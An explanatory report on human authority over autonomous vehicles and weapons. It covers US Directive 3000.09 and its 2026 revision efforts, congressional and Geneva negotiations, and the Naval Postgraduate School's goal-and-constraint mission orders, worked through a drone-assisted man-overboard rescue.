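The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase American policy uses instead of "control". The directive permits autonomous weapons and regulates how the military approves, tests and uses them. It does not require a person to approve every strike, although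 the phrase is often taken to mean that.

The directive puts two groups in charge. Senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. The second group, everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon, must use appropriate care and obey the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

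One design requirement closely related to mission orders is that the weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or obtain further input from an operator before it continues. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle also could not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact. These provisions are much more concrete than "appropriate levels of human judgment", and an engineer can test a design against them.

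The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop (2026), so outsiders have few examples from which to judge how the officials apply the broader phrase.

### The attempt to rewrite American policy

In April 2026 the Pentagon made an unannounced revision to its doctrine on targeting, the official procedure by which US forces decide what to strike. Bloomberg obtained the document and, in a report carried by NDTV, described a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter contrasts present practice, in which a person initiates actions, with future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms of the weapons debate, the operator would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The doctrine also says that the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

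Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official described the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. The doctrine also keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations, whatever automated tools they use. If the AI starts the action, however, a commander will need some other way to influence it, and the doctrine leaves that for later. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but supplies none.

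On 5 June, President Trump ordered a revision of the underlying policy, Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but several passages concern authority. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. It leaves commanders accountable for lawful use. It also tells the military to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on.

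That last instruction followed a dispute about who may set limits on a weapon. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had sought contractual assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. There is a good argument for preventing a supplier from switching off a vehicle mid-mission, because otherwise the commander would be responsible for a mission that an outsider could stop. But that is not a reason for a supplier to sell a system for uses in which it considers the system unreliable.

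In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops and questioned whether the 90-day deadline left time for analysis. There was also a dispute over definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions but keep their structure. The choice affects what a review covers. If a program picks a target and a tired officer forwards it to an ordinary missile crew, the missile is not autonomous, and a review of the missile alone could miss the software that chose the target.

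The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon had apparently not published a replacement directive by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. But the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, and could have done the same with this directive.

Congress, meanwhile, considered putting the rules into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives it more content. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, sets out the requirements. A system must:

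- allow human operators to supervise it, and send them adequate monitoring data
- include ways to intervene or terminate, with fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- comply with international law and the rules of engagement.

The bill would also write the Pentagon's review process into law, create a repository for failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that it would set standards for validation and testing. According to Liang, much of the testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

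These requirements would serve a commander better than the phrase alone, because an inspector can check whether a vehicle keeps records or has a way to terminate an attack. They would be awkward for a submerged vehicle that cannot send monitoring data or receive orders for hours. The Naval Postgraduate School's whole approach depends, at least for armed missions, on whether supervision through limits set before launch would satisfy the statute.

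None of this is law yet. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Its section on autonomous systems, which the House Armed Services Committee lists as an "update of policy", leaves more to the Pentagon than the Senate's does. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from 17 November, reports that committee staff were negotiating a compromise and that both bills expire on 3 January 2027. The provisions may well return even if this bill expires, because the Democrats won both chambers in November and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the text behind the Senate provisions, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

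The Senate bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Pentagon is already building one, the Autonomous Warfare Command, and wants it to reach initial operation by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's organisers as writing that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congressional support looked doubtful in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Under the Senate bill, the command would train and equip forces for other commands to use in operations, so it would not replace the commander who approves a particular mission.

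### Geneva and the unsettled treaty

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one, people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Another refers to a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles are not legally binding, but the members have agreed as a matter of policy that nobody can escape responsibility by claiming that a machine made the decision.

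A group of government experts then drafted more detailed text. Its 2024 and 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining "judgement", the word the Americans preferred, with "control", the word many other states wanted. The compromise makes some sense, since a gun that defends a ship in open water may need less supervision than a drone over a town, but states still have to settle how much is appropriate. By November 2026 the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal nature, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

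The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a similar compromise. The experts have two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. Anews reports that they may recommend making it a binding protocol, but they don't have to. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement.

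Supporters of a treaty object that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. In an AP report carried by WFTV, the International Committee of the Red Cross contrasts them with a bullet, whose path a soldier can foresee. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. A person who doesn't know what the weapon will strike, or when, has trouble doing any of these. The Red Cross would therefore ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. The UN human rights office fears that such weapons will also spread to criminals and armed groups, though a treaty between states would restrain those groups only indirectly.

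The United States and Russia have long argued that existing law already covers these weapons. American officials add that better sensors and guidance could spare civilians, and the June memorandum repeats the hope of "precise operations". Military powers also want freedom to develop the technology while their rivals do. Existing law does apply, but it mostly governs what an attack may do and leaves open how closely a person must supervise the machine that carries it out. Precision doesn't settle that question either, because a weapon can accurately hit the wrong target.

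Supporters could write a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997. They would probably get stronger rules sooner, but without the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

For now, who is in charge depends more on the mission than on the vehicle. The last two rows of the table use the US Navy as an example.

| Mission | Who must decide | Under which rule |
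|---|---|---|
| Civil rescue | The ship's master, aboard or ashore, decides whether and how to help; the search and rescue service may requisition the ship | The flag state's law under UNCLOS Article 98, and SOLAS chapter V; also the voluntary MASS Code for large cargo ships |
| Naval rescue | The commanding officer, or the senior officer present | US Navy Regulations and the 1958 Convention on the High Seas; SOLAS chapter V exempts warships |
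| Armed mission | The commander who authorises the force and the operator who uses the weapon; senior officials approve most autonomous weapons beforehand | The law of war, the rules of engagement and Directive 3000.09, probably still in its 2023 version |

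## Writing a mission as goals, outcomes and limits

Whoever has authority over a mission must turn their decisions into an order that a vehicle can carry out. The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) group has long explained its method with the same example, a "search and sample" mission in which an uncrewed submarine searches two areas, collects an environmental sample and meets another vehicle. No lives are at stake in this mission, but the group writes its rescue missions in the same notation.

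### From a list of tasks to a branching order

A human crew could work from a plain list:

1. Search area A.
2. Take an environmental sample from area A.
3. Search area B.
4. Go to area C and meet vehicle 2.
5. Go to the recovery position.

The list only covers the case where every task succeeds. A submarine captain who finds nothing in area A can ask for instructions or use their own judgement. The group doesn't rely on a robot to do either, so the order has to give the next step after a failure as well as after a success. The group then calls the tasks "goals", because the mission can now continue when one fails or is skipped.

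| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Take a sample from area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Meet vehicle 2 in area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

The vehicle takes a sample only if its search of area A succeeds. After searching area B, it goes to meet vehicle 2 regardless of what it found, then returns home whether or not vehicle 2 arrived.

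Brutzman, McGhee and Davis (2012), in *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking*, rehearsed this order with a program that issued each command and a person who gave the vehicle's replies. The exercise made them doubt the branches of goal 2. They asked why the vehicle should go home after failing to get a sample when it could try again in area B, and why it should carry on after getting one if the purpose was to get a sample. The program had followed the order correctly, and they concluded that only a higher authority could decide what the order should have been. The group kept the same branches in later versions of the example.

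The ways the mission can run are easiest to count backward from the last goal. Goal 5 can end in 2 ways. Both outcomes of goal 4 lead to goal 5, so there are 2 + 2 = 4 runs from goal 4. Both outcomes of goal 3 lead to goal 4, so there are 4 + 4 = 8 runs from goal 3. Goal 2 leads to goal 3 if it succeeds and to goal 5 if it fails, so it has 8 + 2 = 10. Goal 1 leads to goal 2 or goal 3, so the whole mission has 10 + 8 = 18 runs. A person who takes a minute over each can rehearse them all in 18 minutes.

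The 2012 rehearsal had only six cases because the program didn't prompt for the outcomes of goals 3 and 4. Each of these leads to the same next goal whatever its outcome, so six cases were enough to check the sequence. But the people rehearsing never had to consider a vehicle returning without having met its partner.

### Limits on how the vehicle may work

Nothing in the order so far stops the vehicle from searching area A thoroughly while crossing a busy shipping lane near the surface. The group therefore adds six constraints:

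1. The vehicle's navigation stays within acceptable limits of accuracy (whole mission).
2. All safety equipment works (whole mission).
3. All mission systems work (goals 1 to 3).
4. The vehicle stays either 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep (goals 1 to 4).
5. It can detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres (whole mission).
6. It keeps at least 1,000 metres from any surface vessel it detects.

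The detection range gives the vehicle time to keep its distance. A ship doing 20 knots needs about six and a half minutes to close from 5,000 to 1,000 metres, and in that time a submarine moving at 2 metres a second can cover nearly 800 metres. The distance rule can't sensibly apply to the whole mission, though, because the vehicle has to approach a ship that is waiting to pick it up. Whoever writes the constraint must also decide when it stops applying.

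The vehicle must be able to test each constraint and get a yes or a no. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) allows that answer to come from a human supervisor, a simulation or the vehicle's own sensors. "Acceptable limits" of navigational accuracy can't be tested until someone replaces the phrase with a figure. The figure also has to be right. A vehicle required to stay at least twenty metres deep could still hit a supertanker, because some draw more than that when fully loaded.

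### A third way for a goal to end

In the 2013 paper, breaching a constraint counted as failing the goal. This rule was simple, and it at least made the vehicle stop what it was doing. But the right response to a breach often differs from the right response to a failure.

Suppose equipment starts to malfunction during the search of area A, so that the vehicle is about to break the rule that all mission systems must work. If this counts as a failure rather than a breach, the order sends the vehicle to search area B, where the same rule applies and the same fault will stop it again. It would do better to skip to the meeting with vehicle 2, where the rule no longer applies. A failure also gives the commander different evidence from a breach. If the vehicle has searched all of area A and found nothing, the area is probably empty, but if it broke off halfway, the commander has learned little about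 the rest.

The same paper suggested a separate outcome for breaches, partly to help people trace afterwards which limits had affected a mission. The group later adopted this outcome and called it an exception. It covers imminent breaches and anything unplanned. In the group's test runs, an exception in goal 1 leads to goal 4, an exception in goal 4 sends the vehicle home, and an exception on the way home aborts the mission.

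In principle a writer could get the same effect from extra two-way branches, so the third outcome makes missions clearer but doesn't make new kinds of mission possible. By 2022 Brutzman and colleagues had also narrowed the meaning of failure, so that a goal fails only when the vehicle cannot recover. If an engine doesn't start at the first attempt, for example, the goal is still under way.

Constraints on the whole mission need particular care because they still apply after an exception sends the vehicle to another goal. If the vehicle's navigation becomes too inaccurate during goal 1, the exception sends it to goal 4, where the same constraint causes another exception. The same happens on the trip home, and the mission aborts. One of the group's test runs followed this sequence. A commander who would prefer the vehicle to surface and get a satellite fix has to add a goal for that and exempt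 it from the constraint.

The third outcome also makes the mission take longer to rehearse. The number of runs depends on where the exceptions lead. The table uses the branches from the group's test runs and assumes that exceptions in goals 2 and 3 send the vehicle home.

| Starting from | An exception leads to | Runs with two outcomes | Runs with three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 5 | Mission aborted | 2 | 3 |
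| Goal 4 | Goal 5 | 4 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| Goal 3 | Goal 5 | 8 | 9 + 9 + 3 = 21 |
| Goal 2 | Goal 5 | 10 | 21 + 3 + 3 = 27 |
| Goal 1 | Goal 4 | 18 | 27 + 21 + 9 = 57 |

A patient person can check all 57 runs. But a mission that always attempts all ten of its goals has 1,024 possible runs if each goal has two outcomes and 59,049 if each has three, and only a computer can try them all. People can still check the branches one at a time, since ten goals with three outcomes each have only 30 branches. This will reveal a branch that leads to the wrong goal, but probably not a poor combination of branches, such as a run in which the vehicle comes home without a sample although it never tried area B.

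People can check every possible run of a mission and still miss an error. For the 2012 paper, the group added a question before each goal about whether the vehicle could carry it out ethically. Eight yes-or-no questions could in theory produce 256 sequences of answers, but most runs end early, and only 19 were possible. The three researchers went through all 19 and agreed that the program applied their constraints correctly. One constraint was that if the vehicle could not ethically search area A, it should go to goal 4, the meeting. A year later, Brutzman and colleagues printed that constraint above a test transcript in which the vehicle goes on to area B, which is goal 3, instead. The total of 19 also fits a program that goes to area B, not one that goes to the meeting. The researchers therefore seem to have missed a wrong branch in a five-goal mission, even though they checked every run.

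### Captain, watch officers and crew

The table of goals is the top of three layers in the vehicle's software. The group modelled these layers on a submarine's crew, used them earlier in Phoenix, and calls the design the Rational Behavior Model. Byrnes, Healey and colleagues (1996) presented it to naval engineers in *The Rational Behavior Software Architecture for Intelligent Ships*.

The strategic level (the captain) holds the table of goals, starts one goal and waits for it to end, without calculating position or time. The tactical level (the watch officers) carries out the goal and maintains the vehicle's model of its surroundings, so it is the first level to detect that a constraint is at risk of being violated. The execution level (the crew at the controls) adjusts the rudders, diving planes and engine many times a second.

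Suppose the strategic level starts goal 1. The tactical level plans a pattern of parallel lanes across area A, and the execution level holds the vehicle on each lane at the right depth. A ship then appears on sonar and heads straight for the vehicle. The tactical level steers away, but it can't both stay in the area and keep 1,000 metres from the ship, so it reports an exception. The strategic level looks up the exception branch of goal 1 and starts goal 4.

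The strategic level receives one of only three responses to each goal, and the response can come from a real vehicle, a simulator or a person at a keyboard. People can therefore rehearse the actual strategic order rather than a simplified copy. In Prolog, the logic language the group used for its early missions, the part that runs any order took only 14 lines and the search-and-sample order took 28.

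The NPS group keeps AI out of the strategic level but would accept it for particular tactical tasks, because the order has a branch for every way those tasks can end. *Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy* (Thierauf, 2025) describes mission software that integrates AI more closely, combining symbolic decisions with machine learning and fast reactions to the surroundings. The software was tried out on Sentry, a deep-sea research vehicle. Its symbolic part is meant to make the vehicle's behaviour understandable, repeatable and provable, which the NPS group also wants from its strategic level.

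### The mission as a formal machine

The group's name for the strategic level is a Mission Execution Automaton (MEA). It puts into mathematical form the kind of finite-state mission that the group first ran on Aries. The group defines an MEA as

M = (Q, Γᵢ, Γᵣ, b, δ, γ, q₀, F)

and adds two further symbols, C and τ, for constraints.

| Symbol | What it stands for | In the search-and-sample mission |
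|---|---|---|
| Q | The states | Goals 1 to 5, "complete" and "aborted" |
| q₀ | The first state | Goal 1 |
| F | The final states | "Complete" and "aborted" |
| Γᵢ | The commands to the tactical level | "Search area A" and so on |
| Γᵣ | The possible responses | Success, failure, exception |
| γ: Q → Γᵢ | The command for each state | γ(1) = "search area A" |
| δ: (Q \ F) × Γᵣ → Q | The transition function, which gives the next state for each state that isn't final and each response | δ(1, success) = 2, δ(1, exception) = 4 |
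| b | A blank command, which gets no response, so the machine stops | γ(complete) = b |
| C | The constraints | The six limits |
| τ | The constraint mapping, which gives the constraints that apply in each state | τ(5) = {1, 2, 5} |

(The last entry assumes that the vehicle may approach the ship that picks it up.)

The machine starts in state q₀. It sends the command that γ assigns to that state, along with the constraints from τ, and waits for a response. When one arrives, δ gives the next state, and the process repeats until the machine reaches a final state. The MEA is related to the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which uses a fixed table of rules to read and write on an endless tape. In the MEA, a vehicle or a person takes the place of the tape. One general program, the Mission Execution Engine, can then run any order, so engineers don't have to write and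 test a new controller for every mission.

The transition function depends only on the current goal and how it ended, not on earlier goals. This keeps checking manageable but makes some missions awkward to write. For example, if the commander wants the vehicle to act differently after the meeting if it has no sample, the order needs two copies of goal 4, one for a vehicle with a sample and one for a vehicle without.

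### The order in AVCL

To give an order to a vehicle, the group writes it in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL). AVCL is a form of XML, a widely used text format that puts labels in angle brackets around pieces of data. Goal 1 could look like this, without the coordinates of the area:

```xml
<Goal id="Goal1" title="Search area A"
      nextOnSuccess="Goal2"
      nextOnFailure="Goal3"
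      nextOnException="Goal4">
  <Search datumType="area" requiredPD="0.8"/>
  <Duration value="6000"/>
</Goal>
```

The three "nextOn" entries are the branches. "PD" is the probability of detection, set here so that the search must be thorough enough to find a target, if there is one, four times out of five. The time limit for the goal is 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. The fragment specifies the result, and the tactical level chooses the route. In 2013 the language had 12 types of goal, including search, patrol, rendezvous and environmental sampling, as well as jam, demolish and attack.

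An AVCL file contains some text for people and some for the vehicle, and the two can disagree. *SailorOverboard.xml* (Brutzman, 2019) sets out the group's rescue of a sailor in the water. One goal has the title "Search for Sailor", but the task inside it is to mark a target with dye. Another goal's description includes an instruction not to interfere with the rescue. This is one of the most important limits on the mission, but it appears only in the description, and the file contains no constraint that a vehicle could test. The file still has "TODO" notes, so the group probably meant to fill these gaps. But a commander who read only the titles and descriptions would be approving a different mission from the one in the code. Software can catch some mistakes in an order before launch, but only if it has a rule to check the order against.

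### Loops and time-outs

The search-and-sample order never sends the vehicle back to an earlier goal. If it required the vehicle to search area A again after every failure, the mission could run in infinitely many ways, and nobody could rehearse them all or be sure that the vehicle would ever return. For the same reason, the group's original rules exclude goals that the vehicle can never reach or can never leave.

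Repetition is less of a problem when the order limits it. If the vehicle may search area A up to three times before moving on, each of the three searches can succeed and lead to the 10 runs from goal 2, and a third failure leads to the 8 runs from goal 3. That makes 38 runs (3 × 10 + 8) instead of 18.

Many tasks at sea repeat until something changes. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, by Brutzman and colleagues, lists ways to stop a repeating task, such as a maximum number of attempts, a deadline, low power, damage, danger to friendly vessels or an order from a person. By 2022 the group accepted loops at the strategic level if they had time-outs. *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) had already shown a lifeboat mission in which the vehicle keeps tracking and reporting until conditions change. People can choose the vehicle's next task through orders or presets,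 which are decisions they make before launch in case no order can reach it.

A time-out guarantees that a loop ends but doesn't fix how many times it repeats. A tester who wants to count the runs must either work out how many times the task could repeat before the time-out or also set a maximum number of attempts.

Below the strategic level, loops are unavoidable. To search an area with unmapped obstacles, for example, the vehicle can divide it into cells and move from one to the next, checking each for the target. When it reaches a dead end, it backs up and marks the cell it has left as if it were an obstacle. The number of steps depends on the terrain, and nobody can test every possible seabed, so testers can confirm only that each step leads to the correct next one. The search will eventually end if the area is finite, but the battery could run out long before then.

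The tactical level therefore sets a maximum time for each task and counts any task that runs over as a failure. The strategic level already has a branch for failure, so the mission can continue as planned even though nobody has proved the search software correct. This protects the mission from any fault that makes a task run too long, but not from one that makes a task end too soon with a false report of success.

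Oceanographers use similar safeguards for practical reasons. The mission script *canon esp bowtie*, from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI), keeps an underwater sampling vehicle at least 5 metres above the sea floor, no deeper than 110 metres and at least 2 kilometres offshore for the entire mission. The script includes a note that missions "should almost always start with a timeout".

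### When the writer leaves out a branch

A mission with 20 goals could need up to 60 branches, many of them repetitive. The legend on the 2019 diagrams therefore gives default rules. Every goal that doesn't end the mission must have a success branch. If a goal has no failure branch, a failure follows the success branch. If it has no exception branch, an exception follows the mission's global exception branch, or the failure branch if there is no global one.

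The defaults are convenient for goals such as searching area B, where the vehicle moves on whether it succeeds or fails, but they are dangerous for others. Suppose a rescue drone has the goal "confirm that the boat has reached the sailor", followed on success by "return to ship". If the writer forgets the failure branch, the drone flies home even when no boat has arrived, and leaves the sailor alone. If the mission also has no global exception branch, the drone treats an exception as a failure, and the failure as a success. It then responds to an imminent breach of its limits by returning to the ship, as if the boat had reached the sailor.

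If a goal leaves out all three branches, the Naval Postgraduate School software that converts AVCL files for checking treats it as the end of the mission, so a writer who forgot them could stop the vehicle partway through.

Requiring all three branches for every goal that doesn't end the mission would be safer, even when two of them lead to the same place. Brutzman does this throughout the sailor-overboard file, which adds a few words per goal. A reader can then tell that someone chose to treat failure like success and didn't just forget it. Under a less strict rule, any goal that failed without a failure branch would go to the global exception, where the vehicle halts and waits for orders. But halting isn't always safe in a rescue, so the writer would still have to think about each goal.

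### Limits outside the mission order

The roboticist Ronald Arkin puts the limits in a separate piece of software, the "ethical governor", which is part of the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's project on an artificial conscience. It examines each lethal action the robot is about to take and blocks any that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement, whatever the mission. In the NPS method, the limits belong to a particular order, and a breach ends the current goal.

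The 2013 paper illustrates the difference with an uncrewed submarine following an enemy submarine, which escapes into a marine reserve that vessels may not enter. The NPS vehicle either goes home or refers the decision to a commander, depending on what people wrote in the order. It doesn't weigh the law against the value of the pursuit.

With a governor, nobody has to remember to include the laws of war in each new order. An NPS constraint protects people only if somebody wrote it into the order and applied it to the right goals. But a governor that blocks an action doesn't provide a new plan, whereas an NPS order can give a next step for every exception. A governor's general rules also leave more for the machine to decide at the critical moment. It has to work out whether a particular boat is a lawful target, while an NPS order can require the vehicle to stop and ask. An armed vehicle could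 reasonably have both, with the governor as a backstop in case the writer of the order forgot something.

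## Placing approvals and overrides in a man-overboard rescue

An order that makes a vehicle stop and ask must also specify who answers and what the vehicle does while it waits. "Sailor Overboard", the simplest of the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) group's missions, is a good mission for working this out because the ship is close enough for an operator to step in at almost any moment. Brutzman and colleagues designed it for an air or surface vehicle that helps the crew carry out their usual emergency procedure. They want every action and reaction to be immediate.

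### The published order

The mission has five working goals and three end states. Brutzman's AVCL file gives these branches:

| Goal | Success | Failure | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deploy and launch | Goal 2 | Goal 7 | Goal 8 |
| 2. Rendezvous with sailor | Goal 4 | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search for sailor | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 4. Track sailor until safe | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
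| 5. Proceed to recovery | Goal 6 | Goal 7 | Goal 8 |
| 6. Halt and prepare for recovery | End (success) | | |
| 7. Halt and deploy recovery beacon | End (failure) | | |
| 8. Halt and await further orders | End (exception) | | |

The drone flies to the sailor's best known position and searches only if it finds nobody there. "Recovery" in goals 5 to 7 means recovering the drone, not the sailor.

Counting backward from goal 5 gives 29 possible runs, few enough for a person to go through in half an hour. Yet an earlier version, from December 2019, still sent the drone to meet the sailor if it had failed to launch. If the drone failed to get home, it went back to goal 2, so the mission could loop forever. An exception on the way home led to the success end state. Brutzman (2022), in *corrected mission sequence, see diagnostic analysis in teams chat*, fixed these branches and one other in June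 2022.

Even in the corrected order, only two of the nine routes to goal 5 follow successful tracking. On the other seven, the drone has lost the sailor, never found the sailor, or met a problem it couldn't handle. All nine can end in goal 6, which the file describes as "Operations complete, final success state". Brutzman and colleagues want an officer to be able to look at an order and say "I understand and approve". To say that of this order, an officer would need to know that "success" may mean only that the drone got back.

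In *Jon's initial example mission in Python*, Brutzman published another version of the mission, translated from a program by McGhee. A person played the part of the drone and went through all 19 possible runs. In this version, a failed search or an exception in any goal leads straight to "Halt and await further orders", and 11 of the 19 runs end that way.

If a search fails and the operator says nothing, one version brings the drone home and the other halts it in place. A comment in the Python code marks one of the changed branches as a "deviation" but gives no reason for it. Neither version seems right for a rescue, because the drone stops looking for the sailor in both, though a halted drone stays nearby.

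### Who decides what, and what silence means

The AVCL file contains no approval points, so the table takes the operator's powers from the 2020 report and the mission diagrams by Brutzman and McGhee. Their first diagram, from August 2019, leaves the opening decision as a question, "Human decision or automatic launch?" The eight-goal version from that November omits the question without resolving it. The table's last column follows the branches and time limits in the AVCL file.

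| Goal | The drone decides | The operator decides | If the operator says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Launch | Whether it is fit to fly | Possibly whether to launch; the group left this open | An automatic drone launches. One that needs an order runs out of time after 5 minutes, and the mission ends |
| 2. Rendezvous | Its route, and whether it has found the sailor | Whether to correct the position or take manual control | It starts tracking if it finds the sailor and searches if it doesn't |
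| 3. Search | Its search pattern, and what counts as a sighting | Whether to redirect it | It goes home if it finds nobody within 100 minutes |
| 4. Track | How to keep the sailor in view | Whether it should stand off, hand over control or leave | It goes home after 100 minutes at most, whether or not the sailor is safe |
| 5. Proceed to recovery | Its route back | Whether to send it out again | It returns to the ship or another recovery point |
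| 6 to 8. End states | Nothing more about the mission | When to pick it up, or what to order next | It stays halted |

Many small drones can't fly for the full 100 minutes, so a low battery would probably end the tracking first. That would be an exception, which also sends the drone home.

### Approval, veto or free action

A planner can set the operator's authority over the drone's actions in three ways. An approval point keeps the operator in the loop, and the drone acts only if the operator approves. A veto keeps the operator on the loop, and the drone acts after a short countdown unless the operator stops it. With free action, the drone acts at once and reports, and the operator can only override it afterwards.

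Which one suits a decision depends on what a delay would cost, what a mistake would cost, whether anyone could undo the mistake, and whether the operator knows something that the drone doesn't. These considerations fit into a rough inequality. Asking for approval is worthwhile if

p × c × H > D

where p is the chance that the drone's proposal is wrong, c is the chance that the operator would notice, H is the harm the mistake would do after people had undone what they could, and D is the harm from waiting. The left side is the harm that asking prevents. An operator may also refuse a proposal that was right, which counts against asking. Nobody can measure these quantities during an emergency, but a planner can compare them roughly beforehand. The inequality also exposes a common mistake. If the operator knows nothing that the drone doesn't, c is close to zero and an approval adds only delay,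 however serious the decision is.

The one exception is choices that depend on what people value rather than on facts that either side might have wrong. A person has to make those choices because a person has to answer for them.

Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, describe both arrangements for a river-rescue system they developed with emergency responders. A drone with more autonomy starts tracking a possible person as soon as its detector's confidence is high enough and requests confirmation while it tracks, whereas one with less autonomy requests confirmation before it starts.

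At sea, it is usually better for the drone to start tracking before the operator answers. If it kept flying its search pattern at 15 metres a second while the operator took 20 seconds to answer, it could end up 300 metres past the sailor. If it tracks first and the object turns out to be a fender, it loses 20 seconds of searching.

But the balance can shift during a mission. In weather that the detector's training didn't cover, p rises, and a drone that stops for every whitecap has little time to search. Agrawal and colleagues therefore let the operator revoke the drone's permission to track without approval, and restore it later.

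### Ordering the launch

In a hypothetical case, a ship is moving at 10 metres a second (about 19 knots) when someone raises the alarm, and the sailor is 900 metres astern. The drone flies at 15 metres a second in still air. If it launches at once, it reaches the sailor in 900 ÷ 15 = 60 seconds. If the operator takes 30 seconds to approve the launch and the ship holds its course, the sailor is then 1,200 metres away. The flight takes 80 seconds, so the drone arrives 110 seconds after the alarm.

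| Launch rule | Wait | Distance to fly | Arrival after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free action | None | 900 m | 60 s |
| Veto within 5 seconds | 5 s | 950 m | 68 s |
| Approval that takes 30 seconds | 30 s | 1,200 m | 110 s |

Thirty seconds of deliberation delays the drone's arrival by 50 seconds, because the drone has to fly back over the distance the ship covered in the meantime. With the ship moving at 10 metres a second and the drone at 15, each second of waiting adds 1 + 10/15, or about 1.7 seconds. Against a 10-metre-a-second wind, the drone makes only 5 metres a second over the water, and each second of waiting adds three. If the ship could stop instantly, each second of waiting would add only one, but large ships take minutes to stop.

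By the same arithmetic, a sailor who is 900 metres astern when the alarm sounds has already been in the water for 90 seconds. A sensor that detected the fall immediately would save more time than any change to the launch rule.

Fifty seconds may not matter much for finding the sailor. Angelis and Boukas (2026), in *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling*, simulated drones that predict where a person will drift and search the likeliest places first. On average, their best method found the person more than 80 per cent of the time, even when the drone started 20 minutes late and its detector picked up only 30 per cent of the people it should have detected. But the simulation assumes that the place where the person fell is known almost exactly, so its results apply more to a late launch than to a late alarm.

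The delay could matter more for the sailor's survival. Cold water can make people gasp and inhale water within the first minute or two, and a drone that arrives by then could drop something that floats. Angelis and Boukas cite a cruise industry figure that only 28.2 per cent of people who fell overboard between 2009 and 2019 survived.

If the alarm is false, the operator can call the drone back. But a launch could do irreversible harm at the ship, where the rotors could injure someone on deck or the drone could fly into the path of a helicopter. The people on deck can see these dangers and the drone may not, which favors giving them a veto. The commander gives standing permission in the mission order for the drone to launch when the alarm sounds, and a crew member beside it has five seconds to stop the launch.

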